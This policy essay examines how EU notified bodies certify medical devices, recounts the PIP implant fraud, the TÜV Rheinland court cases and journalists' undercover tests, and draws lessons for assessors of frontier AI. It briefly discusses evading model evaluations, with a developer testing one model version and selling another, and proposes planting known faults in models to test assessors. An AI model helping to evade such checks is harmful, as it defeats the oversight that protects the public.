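# What the failures of medical-device notified bodies teach about the technical capacity of AI assessors

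## What notified bodies do and why AI policy looks to them

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private firm, that an EU member state has authorised to check products against EU law before sale. In medicine, these bodies assess devices such as pacemakers, hip replacements and X-ray machines, and the manufacturers choose and pay them. *Conformity Assessment of Medical Devices* (Stange and Julian, 2026) contrasts this system with the American one, in which a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration, approves novel devices itself. In Japan, private certifiers handle low-risk devices and a public agency handles the riskier ones.

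The European rules for most medical devices go back to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (1993), the Medical Devices Directive (MDD). Until then, member states ran their own certification and inspection procedures, and the Council wanted to remove these barriers to trade while keeping a high level of protection for patients. The stricter Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, replaced the MDD but kept the same basic steps for getting a device from manufacturer to market.

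### From manufacturer to CE marking

In each member state, a designating authority decides which organisations may act as notified bodies and supervises them afterwards. Under the MDD, it assessed candidates against a short list of criteria on staff, competence, facilities and impartiality. The member state then notified the European Commission (hence the name), which gave each body an identification number and published the list. A manufacturer could apply to any body on the list whose designation covered its type of device.

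Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the legal requirements, then took place between those two private parties. If the device passed, the body issued a certificate. The manufacturer itself declared that the device complied and put the CE marking on it, along with the body's number. Member states then could not obstruct the device's sale unless they had grounds to invoke their safety powers. Because a certificate from any notified body opened the whole European market, patients in every country depended on even the weakest body.

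A device's risk class determined how much scrutiny it received. The European Commission (2012) gave examples of the four classes when it proposed to replace the MDD: sticking plasters in Class I, tracheal tubes in Class IIa, X-ray machines and bone plates in Class IIb, and heart valves, total hip replacements and breast implants in Class III. Manufacturers of Class I devices could generally vouch for their own products, while Class III devices needed explicit prior authorisation from a notified body.

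The European Commission's *Commission Directive 2003/12/EC* (2003) moved breast implants up one class, from IIb to III, at the request of France and the United Kingdom. Its stated purpose was to make notified bodies examine the design dossier of each implant. Implants already on sale had to be reassessed before March 2004.

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to launch a new silicone implant in 2005 and took the MDD's full quality assurance route. It would apply to one notified body, declare in writing that it had no application pending elsewhere for the same quality system, and hand over documents describing how it designed, made and inspected its products. The body would send a team to the factory, and at least one member needed past experience of assessing the technology. The team had to visit suppliers only "in duly substantiated cases". If the manufacturer's quality system implemented the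 relevant European standards, the body had to presume that the system was adequate.

The manufacturer then submitted a design dossier covering the design, manufacture and performance of the implant. The notified body could ask for further tests or proof before issuing a design certificate, which was valid for at most five years and renewable. The manufacturer then signed its declaration, applied the CE marking and began to sell. After that, the body had to inspect periodically, and the manufacturer had to obtain fresh approval for any design change that could affect compliance. Importantly, the text says the body "may" also visit unannounced and carry out tests, so it was not required to do either.

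In the litigation over the PIP implants, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body on this route had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, 2017). It did have to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate could stand. A body could therefore complete every compulsory step for a Class III implant without testing a single one, as long as nothing had made it suspicious.

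### Three checks that catch different faults

Stange and Julian list three activities in conformity assessment: auditing the quality system, assessing the technical documentation, and testing devices. Stange is an executive at the notified body TÜV SÜD.

A quality-system audit covers how a manufacturer organises design and production, including who has authority over quality, how staff calibrate test equipment, and what happens to items that fail inspection. Auditors do most of this at the factory. They can expose a disorganised company fairly reliably, but find it much harder to catch one that keeps immaculate records of a process it does not follow.

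Notified bodies review the design file away from the factory, often using several specialists. A clinician may notice that the clinical data cover only part of the intended use, or a materials expert may notice that a safety test is missing. These specialists assess the implant as the manufacturer describes it, and they cannot tell from the file whether the factory makes that implant.

Only a product test compares the object with its description. It finds only the faults that the chosen tests measure, in the specimens chosen for testing. If the manufacturer picks the specimens, it can pick good ones, so it matters that notified bodies can take samples from the production site or the market.

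The MDD did offer a route with more testing. Under type examination, the body tested a representative sample of the product. The manufacturer could then choose between a further audit of production and a procedure in which the body tested either every item or a random sample from each batch. For random samples, the Council required that a batch with a faulty share of between 3 and 7 per cent, depending on the product, have only a 5 per cent chance of acceptance. If one faulty item is enough to reject a large batch, the sample size *n* must satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, where *p* is the faulty share. The body would therefore have to test at least 99 items for a share of 3 per cent and 42 for a share of 7 per cent. Testing that many items is expensive when the test destroys them, as a chemical analysis of an implant's filling would, and manufacturers were free to choose another route.

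Document checks were even less thorough for devices below Class III. Before 2010, a notified body did not have to examine the design dossier of a Class IIb device under the full quality assurance route. The amended *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* required notified bodies to assess the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each generic group.

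### Who chooses, who pays and what the state keeps

Manufacturers still choose their notified body under the MDR. Article 53, as reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, lets a manufacturer apply to any notified body with the right designation, but not to two at once for the same procedure. If the manufacturer withdraws its application before the body decides, the body must tell the other notified bodies, which makes it harder to switch quietly from a strict assessor to a lenient one.

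The manufacturer also pays the notified body. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and answers* (2025), non-binding guidance from a committee of member-state representatives, lists pricing and fees among the things the two can discuss before an application. Under the same guidance, a body may not advise a client on how to comply, and it may not pay its staff according to the results of assessments. Even bonuses for general objectives are suspect if they correlate indirectly with the average result. These rules govern how a body treats its employees, but they don't remove its need, as a business, to keep clients who can take their next device elsewhere.

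Public authorities have powers before and after this private transaction but few during it. Before sale, they designate the bodies and settle disputes over a device's class. After sale, under the MDD, they recorded serious incidents, could order a dangerous device off the market, and could act against a manufacturer that had misused the CE marking. They had to withdraw the designation of a body that no longer met the criteria, and a body that suspended or withdrew a certificate had to inform its authority. Authorities can use most of these powers only after somebody has noticed a problem, and the manufacturer and the body it pays are best placed to notice one.

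Oversight has since tightened. National and EU authorities now conduct annual surveillance of notified bodies, and the MDR raised the requirements for the bodies' staff. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) counted 51 bodies designated under the MDR. The proposal would bring more experts from the Commission and other member states into the surveillance, while the home state would remain responsible for it. It would also end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, a trade-press column of September 2026, described the proposal as still under debate.

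### Technical capacity and independence

Technical capacity consists of staff numbers, expertise and access. The MDD's criteria for notified bodies combine these requirements, although a body can meet one and fail another. A body needs enough people for its workload, and those people need to understand the technology, the medicine and how to inspect. They also need access to premises, records and the product itself, with the time and equipment to make use of it. On paper, the MDD gave notified bodies generous access, since they could demand any information they could justify requesting and the manufacturer had to authorise all necessary inspections.

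Independence is the freedom to reach an unwelcome finding without losing income or access. A body can have independence without technical capacity, or the reverse. For example, a completely independent body may have nobody who can read a toxicology report.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, make nearly the same distinctions for assessors of AI. They separate capacity, by which they mean only staff and money, from competence and access, and treat independence as a further characteristic. Keeping the four apart helps in choosing a remedy. A larger budget might help an assessor that missed a fault because it had too few people, but it would not make an assessor report a fault it had kept quiet about to hold on to a client.

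In practice the four affect one another. People learn how to judge implants largely by working for companies that make them, and the Medical Device Coordination Group accepts that notified bodies will usually hire from industry. This creates a problem of independence, so as a rule a recruit may not assess a former employer for three years, and may never assess a device that he or she helped to design or make. Access can also compromise independence when an assessor sees only what the assessed company agrees to show and fears losing that access if its report is harsh.

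### Why the comparison with AI arises

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models and systems that are among the most capable of their time. Their developers know much more about them than outsiders do, including how the models were trained and what internal tests found. An auditor therefore has to obtain information that the audited company controls and then verify the company's claims, which Stein and colleagues call a perennial problem of auditing. A notified body inspecting an implant factory faces the same problem.

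Governments must decide whether public institutes, private auditors or a combination of the two should do the verifying. Stein and colleagues compared nine American auditing regimes in fields such as aviation, finance and medical software. They found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where potential harm was high, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and claims costly to verify. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms, under public oversight, could audit a developer's governance and security and run tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs. The study describes how governments have divided the work, but it did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked and so does not show which division protects people. Notified bodies are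 a useful case because Europe began relying on these private, client-paid assessors to check high-risk products three decades ago, and some of the consequences are on record.

The EU AI Act borrows the notified-body approach for some high-risk systems, but not for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 decision on product safety in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

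The three checks carry over to AI with some adjustment. Auditing a developer's governance resembles a quality-system audit, reviewing its safety documentation resembles reading a design file, and evaluating the model corresponds to the product test. Batch sampling has no obvious counterpart, because every copy of a model is identical. The difficulty is instead in covering the range of things one model can do, and in confirming that the developer sells the same version that the assessor tested.

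### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report on a single scandal can show which check missed the problem and which rule allowed that to happen. But because it starts from a known disaster, it doesn't show how often notified bodies fail. Undercover tests, in which investigators pose as the maker of a bad product, reveal conduct that a notified body wouldn't admit to in an interview. But the investigators choose their targets, and a body that seems willing at a first meeting might still have refused the certificate.

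Outcome studies follow devices after sale and count recalls or safety alerts. They come closest to measuring harm to patients, but they compare whole regulatory systems that differ in many ways besides who certifies the devices. They also cannot easily separate the effects of staffing and fees.

Inspections provide more direct evidence about staffing than surveys do, because officials can check who works at a notified body and what those people are qualified to assess. An inspection can show that a body fell short of the standard, but not that the standard makes devices safer. Surveys cover more bodies and manufacturers and are good for measuring waiting times and workloads, although respondents have a stake in those answers.

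Studying the effect of client-paid fees requires other methods. Under certain assumptions, economists can use theory to predict how an assessor would behave when its client can dismiss it, but they can't use theory alone to determine the size of the effect. To measure that, researchers can run a field experiment in which they randomly assign companies to different ways of appointing and paying assessors, then compare the assessors' reports with the truth. The result holds for the industry and country of the experiment, and applying it to implants or AI models requires further justification.

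Official records under the AI Act can show which bodies are designated and for what, but not how well they assess. Of these kinds of evidence, only direct observation of today's frontier AI assessors, including their staff, their access and the days they had for a test, concerns frontier AI itself. Without a reliable count of what those assessors missed, however, such observation cannot show whether they had enough staff, access and time.

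## Case report: the PIP implants and TÜV Rheinland

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of breast implants, founded in 1991 by Jean-Claude Mas and based at La Seyne-sur-Mer. For more than seven years it filled silicone implants with an unapproved industrial gel. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, audited PIP about once a year and kept renewing its certificates. French courts have disagreed for more than a decade over whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. Their judgments draw on a criminal investigation, so they contain unusually detailed evidence of what the auditors examined.

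### From the first certificate to the inspection of 2010

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system on 22 October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. After breast implants moved up to Class III, PIP also had to submit the design dossier of its silicone implant, which it did on 25 February 2004. TÜV Rheinland issued a design certificate 19 days later and a second one in May 2009.

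In its dossier, PIP declared that it filled the implants with a medical silicone gel from the American supplier Nusil. Criminal investigators later established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002, the month of TÜV Rheinland's first renewal. When PIP submitted the dossier, this description had been false for about sixteen months for at least part of the production.

PIP deleted records of its unapproved gel purchases from its purchasing database. It gave the auditors batch records and manufacturing instructions that described the declared gel, and employees hid the unapproved gel when they learned that an audit was coming. But PIP's records of its Nusil purchases remained accurate and available to the auditors.

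The fraud came to light because implants broke. *Situation update on checking procedures* (2020), from the French health products agency ANSM (called AFSSAPS at the time of the fraud), dates an abnormal rise in premature ruptures to the last quarter of 2009. ANSM's *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013) recounts that a surgeon had also sent in reports and that the agency had asked PIP, without success, to explain the anomalies. The agency's inspectors went to the factory in mid-March 2010 and found that PIP was not using the declared gel. On 29 March the agency suspended sales of the implants. PIP went into liquidation the next day, and TÜV Rheinland suspended the certificates.

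Estimates of the number of women affected differ slightly. FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit* gives more than 400,000 in 68 countries. Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling* gives up to 400,000 in up to 65 countries, including 47,000 in the United Kingdom. In France, ANSM estimated that about 30,000 women had received PIP implants since 2001. By the end of 2012, 2,703 women, or roughly one in eleven of that estimated total, had reported a rupture to the agency (ANSM, 2013).

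The French health ministry recommended removing the PIP implants as a precaution because their gel was inflammatory and they tended to rupture early. The implants also raised fears of cancer, but Vie publique's *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, the French authorities' review of their own checks on PIP, reports that the National Cancer Institute found no higher risk of a rare lymphoma than with other brands.

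### What the auditors examined

TÜV Rheinland told the courts that it had carried out 13 audits, on average 11.5 months apart. The Paris court of appeal noted that none took place in 2005. Auditors from a sister company, TÜV Rheinland France, conducted or joined the audits as subcontractors and signed all but one of the final reports. The commercial court in Toulon found that the auditors told PIP's management the dates of their visits in advance.

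TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system by sampling. It says that auditors on such a visit review some documents, question some employees and follow a few batches through production to confirm that the manufacturer orders, receives, checks and stores its materials as its procedures require. The auditors checked PIP's purchasing department at these visits between November 2004 and February 2009. Several of them told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit.

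TÜV Rheinland's auditors did find faults. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), a companion ruling, lists large and recurrent departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, complaint handling and the monitoring of incidents that harmed patients. At one point the auditors could not check a complaints database that PIP had set up in February 2006. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had corrected each fault in good time. The Paris court looked instead at how the faults accumulated. It found that the auditors had played down the faults' importance and recommended that PIP keep its certification.

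TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant, as it says in *PIP breast implants* (2023). According to the Toulon court, it never took a sample from the production line, never made an unannounced visit and never visited Nusil. Its auditors looked at purchase orders for gel but did not compare the amount PIP had bought with the number of implants it had made.

### Gel bought and implants made

An auditor can make this comparison without any chemistry. Over any period, the gel a factory starts with plus the gel it buys must equal the total it uses, wastes and has left at the end. An auditor who knows the factory's purchases and output can therefore work out the smallest stock it could have started with.

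In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 silicone implants of the certified type, as many as in the previous three years together. To fill them all with Nusil gel, PIP would have needed about six tonnes in stock at the start of the year, assuming a plausible 300 grams per implant. But its purchases of the gel had fallen abruptly from 2002, so it is hard to see how it could have built up such a stock.

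TÜV Rheinland's auditors were at PIP from 24 to 26 November 2004, when almost eleven months without purchases from Nusil should have been visible. The Cour de cassation accepted the lower court's view that this gap was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. The lower court had added that simply asking Nusil how much it had delivered would have confirmed that PIP was filling its implants with something else.

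TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison was far from simple. PIP bought many raw materials, including seven other silicone gels from Nusil, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to identify the orders for one gel, separate the output of one product, calculate how much gel that output required, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. This objection is reasonable where purchases fall 10 or 20 per cent short, but it is much weaker for a year with no purchases of the gel, because then the auditor only has to ask what that year's implants contain.

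The sampling method may help explain the oversight. An auditor who draws a few purchase orders and checks that the company processed them correctly will see only orders that exist. To notice a missing order, the auditor has to start from the finished implants and work back to the materials. Each of PIP's Nusil orders could have looked correct even though the total was too small for the number of implants the company made.

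### What other inspectors found

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the PIP plant in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that the FDA also refused to approve PIP's implants that year. This may not mean that the FDA, a public regulator, caught what TÜV Rheinland, a private certifier, missed.

However, the warning letter concerned saline implants, which contain salt water instead of gel, and PIP did not change its gel until two years later. According to TÜV Rheinland's summary of one appeal ruling, the court treated the refusal as concerning silicone implants, but this is hard to reconcile with the American rules of the time. According to Vie publique, the FDA banned silicone gel implants outside clinical trials in 1992 and did not readmit them until 2006. In 2000 it had just begun to require full premarket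 approval for saline implants.

The American findings were still a warning about how PIP ran its factory, but they did not reach the people who could have used them. TÜV Rheinland said it had never heard of the letter. In their review, the French authorities conceded that their own agency had failed to take account of the American signals.

Public inspectors could also miss the fraud. In 2003, after PIP had changed its gel, the Australian regulator recorded faults at PIP that included holes in the floor and doors open at the same time. Nothing in the French judgments suggests that the regulator noticed the change of gel. The French agency responsible for monitoring the market uncovered the fraud only after ruptures gave it a reason to look.

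### The courts

In November 2013, the commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company liable and ordered them to pay a provisional €3,000 to each of about 1,700 women. According to the law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* (2014), the judges considered that a notified body in effect performs a public function, and that TÜV Rheinland should have visited PIP unannounced and studied its accounts. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that the court held TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it.

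Other courts reached different conclusions. A court in Frankenthal, Germany, had rejected a similar claim in 2013, and a Paris court found that no fault had been proved, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. In July 2015 the court of appeal in Aix-en-Provence overturned the Toulon judgment. By then TÜV Rheinland had paid out €5.8 million, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and the women faced having to repay it.

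Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. She argued that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017. As described earlier, it held that notified bodies have no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, but must act on signs of non-compliance. It added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines whether patients can sue them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided against Schmitt that June.

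In France, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland in January 2017 to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a second case. It concerned 20,000 victims in 14 countries, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. In October 2018 the Cour de cassation set aside the 2015 ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favour. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), the decisive point was that the auditors said they had checked the raw-material records, so they should have noticed the discrepancy and investigated further.

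Three appeal courts then reached different conclusions between January and May 2021. In January, the Versailles court found that TÜV Rheinland had not breached its duties. In February, the Aix-en-Provence court found that it had, and admitted the claims of 13,456 women. It rejected the claims of another 6,205 who could not show that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). In May, the Paris court found a breach only from September 2006, which excluded women who had received their implants earlier, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

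On 25 May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the findings of breach by the courts in Aix and Paris but faulted both courts on the dates. The Aix court had held TÜV Rheinland liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. The Paris court, ruling on a distributor's claim, had held it liable only from September 2006, even though the missing purchases of 2004 were already a sign that something was wrong. The Cour de cassation sent these questions to the court of appeal in Lyon.

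The Cour de cassation kept the EU court's rule but made the duty to act more specific. Once a notified body had signs that a device might not comply, it had to check the devices, check the manufacturer's purchasing documents or arrive without warning. In the French courts' view, a document the auditors had already handled could contain such a sign, even if they had not understood it. Because a notified body had no general duty to open the purchase records, one that never did so might have been harder to blame than one that opened them and noticed nothing.

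Some women have since received more than provisional sums. In February 2023, lawyers for 13 plaintiffs announced awards of €7,000 to more than €37,000 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In January 2024, a court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British (Implant-Register, *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros*, 2024). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings on the certifier's liability, from January and June 2024.

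The outcome therefore depends on where a woman sued. TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, the last of which became final in 2023, and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also rejected claims. In France, it can no longer dispute its breach of duty in the cases that the Cour de cassation decided. The Cour de cassation left the court in Lyon to decide the period for which TÜV Rheinland must pay. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the Lyon judgments could also be appealed.

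### Could any reviewer have caught it?

TÜV Rheinland argues that PIP deceived everybody, including the French authorities. It says its own job was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that no sign of non-compliance ever reached it. The criminal courts did treat it as a victim when they sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud, partly for deceiving TÜV Rheinland. After the 2018 ruling, TÜV Rheinland called the fraud "undetectable" (AFP, *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial*, 2018).

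The broader argument, that no review before sale can stop a manufacturer who intends to make something else afterwards, is right about the first approval. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system five years before the gel changed, and any regulator, including the FDA, could have examined a genuine product in 1997 with the same result.

This argument is less convincing for 2004, because TÜV Rheinland reviewed the design dossier while the fraud was under way. A laboratory could have compared the gel in a finished implant with the gel in the dossier, provided that TÜV Rheinland chose the implant. If half of PIP's stock had contained the wrong gel, the chance that five implants picked at random all contained the right gel would have been about 3 per cent (0.5⁵).

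The argument is much weaker after approval, because a notified body's surveillance is meant to catch changes of this sort. The Aix court thought that an unannounced visit would inevitably have exposed the hidden gel. But according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the French authorities' review concluded that even a surprise inspection would not necessarily have uncovered such an elaborate deception. Neither view can be tested now, and the judges reached theirs already knowing where the gel had been hidden.

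The comparison of gel purchases with implant output is better evidence against the claim that the fraud was undetectable, because it depended on neither surprise nor luck. A manufacturer that expected the check could have forged orders or bought Nusil gel and thrown it away, but a call to the supplier could have exposed the forgery, and real purchases would have reduced the savings from the fraud. PIP did neither, apparently because it had learned that nobody compared the figures.

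Safety data would not have raised the alarm much sooner. TÜV Rheinland, citing the French authorities' review, argued that the cumulative rupture rate of PIP's gel implants from 2002 to 2007 was around 0.04 per cent, in line with other manufacturers, and rose only at the end of 2009. If that is right, the purchase records contained stronger evidence of the fraud than surgeons' reports did for at least five years.

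### Mandate, expertise, access and incentive

TÜV Rheinland tested nothing and always announced its visits because the MDD allowed product tests and unannounced visits but did not require them. A body that did more than the minimum would have had to charge for work its competitors could skip. Changing the legal mandate can fix this part of the failure, and after the scandal the European Commission began asking notified bodies for unannounced visits and sample checks. But the mandate doesn't explain why auditors who did examine purchasing missed a year without purchases.

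That looks more like a failure of expertise, though not of the scientific kind. The auditors needed the habit, common among financial auditors and fraud investigators, of testing one set of records against another. They also needed to know the product. The Paris court criticised them for not having the design dossier with them, which it thought might explain why they did not know the recommendations for using Nusil gel. TÜV Rheinland answered that auditing a quality system and reviewing a design are separate tasks. They are separate in law, but PIP's fraud fell between the two tasks, with one team approving the gel on paper and another checking whether the factory followed its procedures. The judgments do not settle whether TÜV Rheinland had enough auditors or gave them enough days.

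The auditors' access was mostly adequate. They could enter the factory, read the genuine Nusil records and ask for samples. The complaints database was the clearest exception. The larger weakness was advance notice, which let PIP prepare the factory and decide what the auditors would find there, despite their wide legal right of access.

The evidence that commercial incentives influenced the audits is suggestive. TÜV Rheinland France had done business with PIP since 1997, and the Paris court found that it had grown steadily closer to PIP. It handled PIP's commercial relations with the notified body and set the notified body's fee. TÜV Rheinland's own summary of the ruling mentions two auditors who also managed the financial side. TÜV Rheinland denied that any of this had compromised its independence, and said that most of it came after 2006. No court found that an auditor had seen the fraud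 and kept quiet to protect the account. The finding that auditors played down the faults they saw could mean that they had become inclined to accept a good client's explanations, but it could also reflect ordinary carelessness. Separating these explanations requires controlled studies of client-paid fees, which a later section describes.

In frontier AI, the closest equivalent to the changed gel would be a developer that submits one version of a model for testing and sells another. Documents that the developer writes for the assessor would help as little as PIP's batch records did. The assessor would do better to compare what the developer says it trained and released with records it keeps for other purposes, such as computing bills and deployment logs. This requires people who know what the totals should look like, some of whom may come from accounting or security rather than machine learning.

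The PIP case shows that fraud can continue for more than seven years even when auditors visit yearly, have wide legal powers and hold a revealing document. Nobody has counted how many cheating manufacturers notified bodies caught or deterred over the same period, or how many honest ones they assessed well. Deliberate deception is also unusually hard to detect, so an assessor that PIP could fool might still be good at finding the mistakes of companies that are trying to comply, and those mistakes may be far more common. The case also doesn't show that a public assessor would have done better, because the French and Australian authorities dealt with PIP during those years and did not find the gel until 2010.

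## Undercover tests and the search for a lenient notified body

PIP deceived its notified body, so the case reveals little about what happens when a manufacturer's own paperwork shows that a device is dangerous. Journalists have tested this at least twice. In 2012, British reporters asked notified bodies to certify a hip implant whose file described toxic effects, and a few years later a Dutch reporter presented the netting from a bag of mandarins as a surgical mesh. Neither product received a certificate, and much of the dispute over the two tests concerns that fact.

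### The fictitious hip

Reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a British medical journal, posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer. Their product, a hip implant called the Changi TMH (for "total metal hip"), existed only on paper. They modelled it on an implant that its maker had recalled in 2010 on safety grounds. In implants of this type, a metal ball moves against a metal socket, and the wear can release metal ions into the body.

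The reporters openly wrote in the dossier that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions, according to the BMJ's press release, which Medical Xpress published as *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). To find the defect, an assessor only had to read the file and know what the ion levels meant, whereas TÜV Rheinland's auditors would have had to compare two sets of PIP's records to find the fraud.

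In *Undercover action* (2012), the BMJ's editor, Godlee, wrote that the reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies then operating. According to the Mesh Medical Device News Desk, a news site that summarised the BMJ's article, they asked for quotations in five countries and eventually submitted one full application, with a payment, in Slovakia. The body that received it was happy with the design and confirmed that it would approve the hip, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit, but the test went no further. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* (2013) mentions a second provisional approval, in the Czech Republic, but Godlee describes only one submission.

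Most of the other evidence comes from conversations. An official at ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers and "not on the side of patients". EVPU, in Slovakia, was prepared to "cross the line" and give advice, which notified bodies are not allowed to do. An employee of a Turkish body called certification a "money making business", and a Hungarian body said that its clients rarely "if ever" failed. Newcastle University reports that the Czech body varied its fee according to whether the application passed. If so, the body had a direct financial stake in approving the application, in addition to wanting to keep the client.

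Some of the advice concerned marketing. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* recounts that an executive at the Budapest office of SGS, a large inspection company, allegedly explained how to make the Chinese hip look European by having a Hungarian company represent it. EVPU allegedly described a similar arrangement with a British representative. Such arrangements may well have been lawful, but they had no bearing on whether the hip was safe.

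The bodies' omissions are stronger evidence about their technical capacity. Only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant, according to the Mesh Medical Device News Desk. Few said they would insist on a clinical study, and many could not describe what one should look like. The investigators concluded that most notified bodies lacked the capacity to test a manufacturer's data against expert advice. That points to a shortage of expertise rather than the lack of independence suggested by the ITC official's remark. Either could explain why the Slovak body accepted the design, since a reviewer would approve the file whether they did not understand a table of ion levels or preferred not to dwell on it.

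### How the notified bodies answered

ITC said it acted "in full accordance with the law", and EVPU declined to comment. SGS told the Telegraph that its technical review would have flagged the problems with an all-metal hip and that the device would never have received a CE marking. It also defended discussing own-brand labelling as part of understanding a client's regulatory needs.

Hungary's health authorisation office investigated and found that the country's notified bodies had issued no certificate, signed no contract and made no offer, because the data on the device were insufficient. Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources added that the bodies knew the risks of such hips and had informed the reporters properly. The government was clearing firms in its own country, but its factual claims are specific, and nothing in the press accounts contradicts them. The reporters had heard careless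 talk in Hungary but had not obtained an approval.

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, replied in *Telegraph article concerning potentially dangerous medical implants*. It acknowledged that the newspaper's article described practices at three bodies that might raise serious questions, but maintained that the system had met its objectives and needed better implementation. It said the number of notified bodies had almost doubled since the system began, as more countries joined the EU. That October, its members agreed to make a voluntary code of conduct mandatory, though it could bind only bodies that belonged to the association. The code covered organisation, competence management and assessment practice.

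SGS's argument is persuasive for 13 of the 14 bodies, because the reporters had little more than first meetings with them. It is less persuasive for the body in Slovakia, which had the dossier and accepted the design.

The remaining checks might not have helped either. The Changi TMH would have failed the factory visit because there was no factory. A real company with the same bad design would have had a factory, possibly a well-run one, and an auditor could have found its quality system in order even though the hips shed metal.

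The reporters also chose which bodies to approach, so their results cannot be used to estimate how the other 64 would have responded. A different design could produce such an estimate. The BMJ's ethics committee had approved the deception, and Godlee defended it by citing a randomised trial published in 1998, for which the journal had sent out hundreds of copies of a research paper with errors inserted. With enough reviewers and known errors, researchers can calculate how often reviewers catch them. A public authority could test AI assessors in a similar way, by planting a known fault in a model, sending it to several assessors and counting how many report it. Such a test would measure skill best if the assessors had no commercial reason to please whoever sent the model.

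### Intermediaries in Seoul and Hong Kong

During the meetings in central Europe, ITC and another Slovak notified body, 3EC, mentioned that they had representatives in Asia. The reporters followed this up in Seoul, where The Daily Telegraph (2012) described a presentation by ITC's partner. One company there offered certification and a second offered advice on how to obtain it. The president said the two were separate, but an employee later told the reporters that "the working people are the same".

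Certification through Seoul cost $17,000, four times what ITC's own office in the Czech Republic had suggested, and the advice cost another $12,000. Any manufacturer that chose Seoul at these prices was presumably paying for help and a more certain result. The general manager said no application had ever been rejected. His colleague thought the European system was easier than the American one because the manufacturer paid the notified body, which therefore wanted the application to succeed.

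3EC's Hong Kong partner, BS Certification Services, also claimed a 100 per cent success rate. Its representative explained that he reviewed each file before it went to Slovakia and told the client what was missing.

These pass rates could come from a strict assessor or from one that approves everything. If an intermediary sends each file back until it is complete, nearly every file will eventually pass, even with a strict assessor. To tell which kind of assessor was involved, one would need to know how many clients gave up and how much the devices changed, as opposed to the documents. The claims also came from salesmen. ITC Korea later called the meeting "simply a private talk" and said that it had included wrong and exaggerated explanations.

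### The mandarin net and the Implant Files

Jet Schouten, a Dutch television journalist, and Carl Heneghan, a professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, ran the second test. Heneghan wrote a dossier on the advantages of a new mesh for supporting pelvic organs through the vagina, and Schouten illustrated it with pictures of a net for mandarin oranges. At a secretly filmed meeting, officials of the notified body TÜV Austria looked through the dossier and said they could foresee "no problem" with a CE marking, according to the Wisbech Standard, a British local newspaper.

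The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* recounts that the dossier contained a fake literature review and a false claim that the net was equivalent to meshes already on sale. Claiming equivalence was an ordinary way to avoid a new clinical trial. If a device is similar enough to an older one, the manufacturer can rely on studies of the older one, and the notified body's main task is to judge whether the two are alike. Someone who knew surgical mesh might have asked about the material, the pore size or how the net behaves in tissue.

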